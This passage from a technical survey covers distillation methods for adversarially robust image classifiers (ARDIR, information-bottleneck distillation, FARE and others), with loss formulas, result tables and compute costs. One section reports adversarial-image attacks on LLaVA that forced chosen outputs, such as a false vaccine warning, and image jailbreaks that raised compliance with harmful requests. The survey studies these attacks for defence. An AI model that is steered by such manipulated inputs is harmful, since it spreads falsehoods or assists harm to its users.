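Here $\xi$ joins the activations of all layers into one vector. ARDIR divides each channel by the sum of its activations and each layer by the square root of its grid size, so that large layers do not dominate. The distance comes from LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look to people. LPIPS passes two images through one network, whereas ARDIR passes the attacked image through the student and the clean one through the teacher. Both networks are ResNet-18s in the experiments, so every layer has an exact counterpart. If the teacher misclassifies an image, ARDIR replaces the teacher's output with the correct label.

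Takahashi and colleagues also varied the teacher and its input. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 47.87%.

| Teacher | Teacher's input | ARD (%) | ARDIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean image | 48.00 | 49.01 |
| Robust | clean image | 48.24 | 50.14 |
| Robust | image altered to attack the teacher | 47.21 | 47.56 |

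With a robust teacher and clean images, the feature term added 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But an ordinary teacher's features helped too, so only about one point of the CIFAR-10 gain depends on the teacher's robustness. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Takahashi and colleagues chose $\beta$ by its AutoAttack result on the test images.

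The last row shows that weak attacks can overstate robustness. When the teacher received attacked images as input, ARD reached 58.34% accuracy under 20-step PGD, the best figure in the comparison, but its accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack. Takahashi and colleagues attribute this drop to gradient masking.

### Information-bottleneck distillation

The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing features $Z$ that reveal as much as possible about the class $Y$ and as little as possible about everything else in the input $X$:

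$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Features that ignore irrelevant detail should be harder to attack, but earlier evidence for this was weak. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova and Stutz, 2021) found signs of gradient masking in these models and concluded that researchers had overestimated their robustness.

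Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, use a robust teacher to make the principle practical. Mutual information is hard to compute, so they replace each term with a bound. The first becomes the cross-entropy with the teacher's soft labels. For the second, they treat the student's and the teacher's features as the centres of two Gaussian distributions with the same fixed spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centres when the variance is 1, so the second term becomes ordinary feature matching. The loss, called IBD, is

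$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x), p_T(x)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x'), p_T(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\big\|m_T^{i}(x') - m_S^{j}(x')\big\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$. The first two terms are RSLAD's loss, apart from a constant. In the third, both networks receive the same attacked image. The map $m$ is the average over all channels of a layer, resized so that any two layers can be compared. It shows where in the image a layer is active but not which channels are active, whereas MixACM's lists show which channels are active but not where.

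The loss compares every teacher layer $i$ with every student layer $j$ and weights each pair by an attention weight $A_{ij}$. Small trained layers compute these weights from the average activation of each channel, and a softmax makes them sum to 1 for each teacher layer. Because the weights are trained to lower the same loss, they can become larger for pairs that are already similar, which reduces the loss without improving the student.

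With a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 as teacher and a ResNet-18 as student, IBD reached 52.11% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.52% for RSLAD. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, where IBD reached 29.21% and RSLAD 26.73%. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from the soft labels. When Kuang and colleagues replaced them with the correct labels but kept the feature term, robust accuracy fell to 48.35%. Without attacks in training, IBD scored 25.49% under AutoAttack, while two earlier information-bottleneck methods scored 0%.

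### A second teacher for clean images

In July 2026, a different Takahashi and his colleagues added an ordinarily trained teacher to recover some clean accuracy. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, propose two versions. In double distillation, the ordinary teacher provides the soft labels for clean images, and the robust teacher provides the soft labels and features for attacked ones:

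$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x), p_C(x)\big) + \alpha\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x'), p_R(x')\big) + \beta\,F_R(x')$$

Joint distillation also matches the ordinary teacher's features on clean images, replacing $F_R(x')$ with $(1-\alpha)F_C(x) + \alpha F_R(x')$. Here $F$ is the attention-weighted sum from IBD, and the subscripts $C$ and $R$ stand for the ordinary and the robust teacher.

On CIFAR-10, joint distillation raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.02%, and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed about the same (51.81% and 51.89%). On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

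Lowering $\alpha$ might achieve as much as adding the second teacher. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which is low if either is low. Under AutoAttack, joint distillation scored 64.16 at its best, and IBD with $\alpha$ lowered to 0.85 scored 64.19. However, that IBD run used 20 attack steps per update instead of 10.

Adversarial training makes these methods much more reliable than MixACM for small students. Students trained with IBD had 48.82% accuracy under AutoAttack at about a ninth of their teacher's size, and 44.29% at one forty-sixth.

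### FARE: robust features from a teacher that is not robust

All the methods so far need a robust teacher to reach their best results. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces FARE, which trains image encoders using a teacher with no robustness. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. A picture and a matching caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the classes, by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and picking the closest. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, feed the output of CLIP's image encoder into a language model.

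Any attack on the encoder is thus an attack on every system that uses it. FARE fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_0$ with the loss

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|\phi(x') - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

FARE uses a ten-step PGD attack to move the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance. It uses neither labels nor captions. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through the ImageNet images, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

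In FARE, the original encoder only defines what the output should be. Its own accuracy under attack is zero, so the new encoder's robustness comes from the attacks in training. De Palma's CC-DIST uses a loss of the same form but worked only with a robust teacher. CC-DIST seeks provable robustness, while FARE mainly has to keep the embeddings compatible with systems that already use them.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small change to an embedding changes its similarity to any text only slightly. If the old and new embeddings are a distance $d$ apart and the longer one has length $r$, the cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most $2d/r$. For $r = 10$ and $d = 0.5$, the change is at most 0.1. Minimizing the squared distance also keeps the embedding's length stable, which matters because LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use embeddings without scaling them to length 1.

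The main alternative, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP by adversarial training on labelled ImageNet images. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets under the first two attacks in AutoAttack. Both fine-tuned encoders were trained with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
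| FARE | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE lost 12 points of clean accuracy and TeCoA lost 19. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA did better, with 44.3% accuracy at 4/255 compared with 33.3% for FARE, because it had trained on ImageNet's labels. Training FARE at 2/255 instead kept 67.0% clean accuracy but cut accuracy at 4/255 to 20.5%.

The new encoder works in LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, including a false warning about vaccines and a link to a website, by altering 25 images for each. At 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with FARE. At 2/255, it succeeded against the original encoder in 59.3% of cases with 500 attack steps and in every case with 10,000.

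FARE helps less against jailbreaks, in which an altered image makes the model comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE, close to the 13 with an unaltered image. At 64/255, it complied with 23 using FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate robustness.

### Which layer to match

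The best layer to match seems to depend on whether the student trains on attacked images. MixACM does not use them, and its results change greatly with the choice of blocks. Awais and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with different blocks in the loss:

| Blocks matched | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 86.00 | 0.31 |
| Early block | 86.36 | 17.24 |
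| Middle block | 88.30 | 39.37 |
| Last block | 91.18 | 33.13 |
| Middle and last | 90.69 | 52.79 |
| Early, middle and last | 90.69 | 56.15 |
| All, including the first layer | 90.76 | 56.65 |

The middle block contributed most to robustness and the last block most to clean accuracy. Matching both together worked much better than matching any single block. RRM nevertheless reached almost 50% accuracy under a different attack by matching only the last hidden layer, perhaps because a channel's maximum discards information that the full feature vector keeps.

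When the student trains on attacked images, the choice of layers makes little difference. Kuang and colleagues compared three versions of IBD under AutoAttack, all with a ResNet-18 student:

| Feature matching | ResNet-18 teacher (%) | WideResNet-34-10 teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.63 | 51.48 |
| Layers paired by hand | 51.12 | 51.61 |
| Layers paired by attention | 51.46 | 52.11 |

Feature matching added at most 0.83 points, and learned layer pairings beat hand-chosen ones by half a point or less. The 2026 experiments cast doubt on even that small advantage. In one setup, the attention weights became equal within about a dozen passes through the data. Removing the attention module from IBD raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.81% to 51.93%, but removing it from the two-teacher versions lowered their accuracy by about half a point.

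FARE matches even less, only the final class token, which is the vector CLIP's encoder outputs for the image as a whole. The encoder also outputs one vector for each patch of the image. LLaVA uses vectors from the second-last layer, which FARE does not match. Matching all the vectors took more memory and brought no improvement.

This difference probably arises because a student trained only on clean images can learn fragile patterns wherever the teacher's features don't constrain it, and matching features at more depths constrains it further. Attacks during training penalise fragile patterns directly, whichever layer computes them. A student trained without attacks should therefore match at least the middle and last blocks, while for adversarial distillation, matching the last layer or the soft labels is a reasonable default.

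## What each approach needs: labels, fine-tuning, backpropagation and access to the teacher

The choice of method often depends less on reported robustness than on whether the trainer has labelled images, a copy of the teacher, a teacher with the right classes, or enough computing time. In the last column of the table, "probabilities" means that the trainer sees only the teacher's outputs, and "weights" means that the trainer has a full copy of the teacher network.

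| Method | Labels | Fine-tuning of the teacher | Adversarial examples | Gradients through the teacher | Double backpropagation | What must match | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels on clean images, $\alpha = 1$ | none | no | no | no | no | classes | probabilities |
| ARD, $\alpha = 1$ | only in the attack | no | yes | no | no | classes | probabilities |
| RSLAD | none | no | yes | no | no | classes | probabilities |
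| AdaAD | none | no | yes | yes | no | classes | weights |
| IGDM added to ARD | only in the attack | no | yes | no | no | classes | probabilities |
| KDIGA | in the loss | no | no | yes | yes | classes, input size | weights |
| IGAM | in the loss | last layer | no | yes | yes | input size, after conversion | weights |
| RRM | in the loss | only to shorten its features | no | no | no | number of features | features |
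| Frozen features | in the loss | last layer | no | no | no | input size, after conversion | weights |

When $\alpha = 1$, ARD's loss doesn't use labels, but its attack still does. KDIGA and IGAM need labels to compute the input gradients they match, and RRM needs labels, or some substitute, to train the student's last layer.

AdaAD uses no labels and trains the student to match only the teacher's outputs, but it needs the teacher's weights because its attack follows a gradient through the teacher. IGDM transfers information about the teacher's gradients, but it gets this information from the teacher's outputs. It is added to another method and needs labels only if that method does, so it needs none with RSLAD or AdaAD.

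RRM changes the teacher only if the teacher has more features than the student. A new last layer can be trained on a frozen network with only that network's features, but anyone using the finished classifier needs the network's weights, because the classifier contains the network.

### Which backpropagation is extra

Every method runs one backward pass through the student to update its weights. Each step of an attack adds a backward pass through the student to the pixels, and AdaAD also adds one through the teacher. KDIGA and IGAM run one backward pass to the pixels through each network on the clean image, then differentiate the student's input gradient with respect to its weights.

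Only this last operation is double backpropagation. Adversarial training avoids it by treating the finished adversarial example as a fixed input, even though the example depends on the student's weights. KDIGA and IGAM treat the teacher's input gradient as a fixed target, so they backpropagate a second time only through the student's input gradient.

The following table counts the passes in one training step, with a ten-step attack where the method uses one.

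| Method | Student, forward | Student, backward | Teacher, forward | Teacher, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels or RRM on clean images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ARD, $\alpha = 1$ | 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| RSLAD | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| ARD with IGDM | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| AdaAD | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| KDIGA | 1 | 1, plus a longer one | 1 | 1 |
| IGAM | 1 | 1, plus a longer one | 1 | 1 |

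RSLAD needs one more forward and backward pass through the student than ARD because its loss has a term for clean images. IGDM evaluates both networks at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. With ARD as the base, the teacher also processes the clean image, so it makes three forward passes in total. IGAM's discriminator adds a little computation that the table leaves out.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* gives a total of five passes for a training step with a gradient penalty, which suggests that the longer backward pass in KDIGA and IGAM counts as about three ordinary ones.

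IGAM's training time fits this count. Chan and colleagues report the time alongside their CIFAR-100 experiments, in which one of the teachers had the same architecture as the student. With that teacher, an IGAM step takes five student passes and two teacher passes, seven in all, while a step of adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes sixteen. IGAM should therefore take 44% as long as adversarial training, and the measured figure was 43%. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since the passes do not all take equally long.

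### From passes to computation and time

A pass through a large teacher takes far more arithmetic than one through a small student. Goldblum and colleagues count 13.3 billion multiply-add operations for a forward pass through a WideResNet-34-10, 1.1 billion for a ResNet-18 and 0.187 billion for a MobileNetV2. If a backward pass takes as much arithmetic as a forward pass, teaching a MobileNetV2 with the WideResNet takes about 17 billion operations per image with ARD, 28 billion with KDIGA and 283 billion with AdaAD. Storing the teacher's outputs in advance cuts ARD's figure to 4 billion.

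Running times can differ considerably from what the amount of arithmetic suggests. Goldblum and colleagues' clean-image distillation took 5.13 hours and ARD took 41.06, so each of the ten attack steps on the student accounts for about 3.6 hours. That leaves at most 1.5 hours for all the forward passes through the teacher. Based on the amount of arithmetic, each teacher pass should have taken about 36 times as long as an attack step on the student. The student, MobileNetV2, is probably slow because it splits its work into many small operations, which use a graphics card poorly. On these timings, KDIGA would take roughly 12 hours, far less than ARD, although it needs more arithmetic.

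With a ResNet-18 student, passes through the teacher take up most of AdaAD's training time. In Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, attacking only the student saved most of that time and cut memory use from 4,711 to 2,063 megabytes. Adding IGDM to this faster version raised memory use only to 2,611 megabytes.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* describes a cheaper approximation to AdaAD's attack. It computes the teacher's logits and one input gradient on the clean image. At each attack step it then estimates the teacher's logit for the correct class:

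$$z_{T,y}(x+\delta) \approx z_{T,y}(x) + \lambda\,\langle \nabla_x z_{T,y}(x),\, \delta\rangle$$

The other logits stay at their clean values, and the weight $\lambda$ scales the correction. The attack then needs one forward and one backward pass through the teacher instead of ten of each, which makes it nearly four times as fast. The approximation relies on the teacher being close to linear near the image. It also requires the label, which AdaAD's own attack does not use, because the formula corrects only the logit of class $y$.

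### Unlabelled images only

Soft-label distillation on clean images, RSLAD and AdaAD all work unchanged without labels, given a robust teacher and many images of the right kind. So does IGDM when it is added to RSLAD or AdaAD.

ARD needs a small change to its attack, which can use the teacher's most likely class as $y$. When the teacher is wrong, the attack moves the student away from the teacher's answer instead of the correct one. This still suits ARD, which trains the student to keep the teacher's answer under attack.

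KDIGA could use the same substitute after dropping its cross-entropy term. Both gradients would then refer to the same class, even where that class is wrong. RRM could train the student's last layer on the teacher's soft labels. Copying the teacher's last layer would be simpler but riskier, because RRM's cosine distance ignores the length of the features. If the student's features were twice as long as the teacher's, the weighted sum in each logit would double but the bias would not, which could change some decisions. Shao et al. and Vaishnavi et al. test their methods only with labels, so it is unknown how well these versions would work.

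IGAM and frozen features are harder to adapt to a new task because both need labels to train a new last layer.

Even a method that trains without labels needs some labelled images for testing. With 1,000 test images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a failed distillation but too large to choose between RSLAD and AdaAD.

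### A teacher that returns only outputs

If a company lets others query its robust classifier but doesn't share the weights, they can still use soft-label distillation, ARD and RSLAD. RSLAD's attack needs only the teacher's output on the clean image. AdaAD's loss also works if the attack uses only the student.

Using only the teacher's outputs need not make the student less robust. Lee and colleagues' faster version of AdaAD with IGDM needs only these outputs from the teacher, and it beat full AdaAD under AutoAttack by 1.28, 0.31 and 2.05 points with three different CIFAR-100 teachers.

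The teacher does not have to return logits. A trainer can soften ordinary probabilities afterwards:

$$p_i^{t} = \frac{p_i^{1/t}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/t}}$$

IGDM needs differences between logits, and ratios of probabilities can supply them. Lee and colleagues compare these differences with the KL divergence, which presumably requires a softmax first. If so, the result depends only on the probabilities:

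$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z(x+\delta)-z(x-\delta)\big)_i = \frac{p_i(x+\delta)/p_i(x-\delta)}{\sum_j p_j(x+\delta)/p_j(x-\delta)}$$

Rounding can distort both calculations. In the earlier example with logits (6, 2, 0), the softened probabilities at temperature 4 were (0.63, 0.23, 0.14). If the teacher returns its probabilities rounded to two decimals, as (0.98, 0.02, 0.00), the formula gives (0.73, 0.27, 0.00), so the third class's probability falls from 0.14 to zero. For IGDM, a probability rounded to zero can cause division by zero. If the teacher returns only the top class, there are no probabilities to soften, and ARD becomes adversarial training on the teacher's predicted labels.

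The methods also differ in how many teacher queries they need. If the student trains on unaugmented CIFAR-10 images, ARD and RSLAD need 50,000 in total, because they query the teacher only on clean images and can store the outputs. IGDM queries the teacher on two newly altered images for every training image in every pass, or 20 million queries over 200 passes.

The owner of a teacher could also publish its features or input gradients without releasing the weights. At four bytes per number, the soft labels for CIFAR-10's training images take 2 megabytes, 512 features per image take about 100 megabytes, and the input gradients take about 600 megabytes. With stored features, RRM could run without the teacher, as could KDIGA with stored gradients. Storing these outputs for randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image would multiply the sizes.

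Estimating KDIGA's gradients from queries would be very slow. Changing one pixel value at a time takes 3,073 queries per CIFAR-10 image, or about 154 million for the training set.

### A teacher trained on another task

Soft labels from a teacher trained on another task usually refer to the wrong classes, but they can still be used if the teacher's classes include all of the student's. For example, if the teacher gives "cat" 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "truck" 0.2, and the student only has to tell cats from dogs, the trainer can drop "truck" and rescale the other two to 0.625 and 0.375.

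Otherwise the options are freezing the teacher's features and training a new last layer, using IGAM, or matching inner layers with MixACM, leaving out its soft-label term. All three need labelled images from the new task. Only IGAM and MixACM allow the student to have a different architecture from the teacher.

RRM might work too. Vaishnavi and colleagues present it for a student with the same task as the teacher, but RRM's feature term does not depend on the classes. The student could therefore match the teacher's features on the new images while its last layer learns the new labels.

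ARD and KDIGA can also run once the teacher has a new last layer, but their students would copy the outputs of a classifier that may be poor, such as Chan and colleagues' fine-tuned MNIST network. IGAM is less affected because its student learns the classes from the correct labels and uses the teacher only for its input gradients.

### Why robust accuracies from different papers cannot be ranked

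The following figures are all for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels on clean images | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 20-step PGD | 38.21 |
| ARD | WideResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 20-step PGD | 50.42 |
| KDIGA | WideResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 20-step PGD | 17.81 |
| IGAM | WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-32-10 | 100-step PGD | 43.0 |
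| RRM | VGG11 | ResNet-50 | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 49.30 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | WideResNet-34-10 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 54.02 |

ARD's 33-point lead over KDIGA overstates the difference between the methods, because the KDIGA student trained partly on the correct labels and the ARD student did not. With the same loss weights, ARD was only three points ahead.

No fixed correction converts accuracy under PGD into accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and colleagues distilled the same CIFAR-10 teacher into a ResNet-18 with IGDM added to either ARD or AKD. The ARD version was more accurate under PGD (54.37% against 53.69%) but almost three points less accurate under AutoAttack (46.52% against 49.45%). Results are even harder to compare when they use different perturbation limits or distance measures, as with RRM's at a Euclidean limit of 1.0 and KDIGA's on ImageNet at 0.003.

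The choice of teacher often matters more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung tested six methods with fifteen teachers and found that changing the teacher moved each method's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.5 to 11.1 points. With the teacher fixed, the best and worst methods differed by 2.9 to 7.4 points. A weaker method can therefore beat a stronger one if it has a better teacher. ARD reached 50.82% with its best teacher, while IGDM reached 43.92% with its worst.

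With all fifteen teachers in that study, though, RSLAD beat ARD, AdaAD beat RSLAD, and IGDM at least equalled AdaAD. A different student can change this order. With one CIFAR-100 teacher, Lee and colleagues found AdaAD 1.30 points ahead of RSLAD with a ResNet-18 student but 2.38 points behind it with a MobileNetV2.

Two groups can also get different results from the same experiment. Lee and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' tests of AdaAD and its variant AdaIAD, using the same teachers and a ResNet-18 student. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues had found AdaIAD 1.59 points ahead. In the repetition, AdaAD was 0.17 points ahead and scored 1.10 points higher than originally published. Many of the gains reported for new methods are no larger than these differences between the two groups' results.

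None of the papers that introduced these methods compares soft labels, input gradients and features under AutoAttack with the same teacher. They offer only partial comparisons:

- Shao and colleagues compare soft labels with input gradients on CIFAR-10, but only under PGD.
- Lee and colleagues compare soft labels with direct and indirect gradient matching under AutoAttack, but do not test features.
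- Vaishnavi and colleagues compare soft labels with features, using one of AutoAttack's four attacks and a Euclidean limit.
- Awais and colleagues and Kuang and colleagues compare soft labels with features under AutoAttack, but do not run a gradient-matching method with their teachers.

Lee and Chung leave out gradient and feature matching on clean images because they regard it as a separate line of work that gives up some robustness to avoid the computation needed for attacks.

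Researchers have separately added feature matching and gradient matching to RSLAD, each time with a ResNet-18 student, which allows an indirect comparison. Kuang and colleagues' IBD, which matches features, beat RSLAD by 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.48 on CIFAR-100. IGDM, which matches gradients, raised RSLAD's accuracy by 0.97 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 by 3.02 points with one teacher and 1.57 with another. The CIFAR-100 gain from features falls between IGDM's two gains, so we can't tell from these figures which addition is better. A direct test would add each term to RSLAD in turn, with the same teacher and student.
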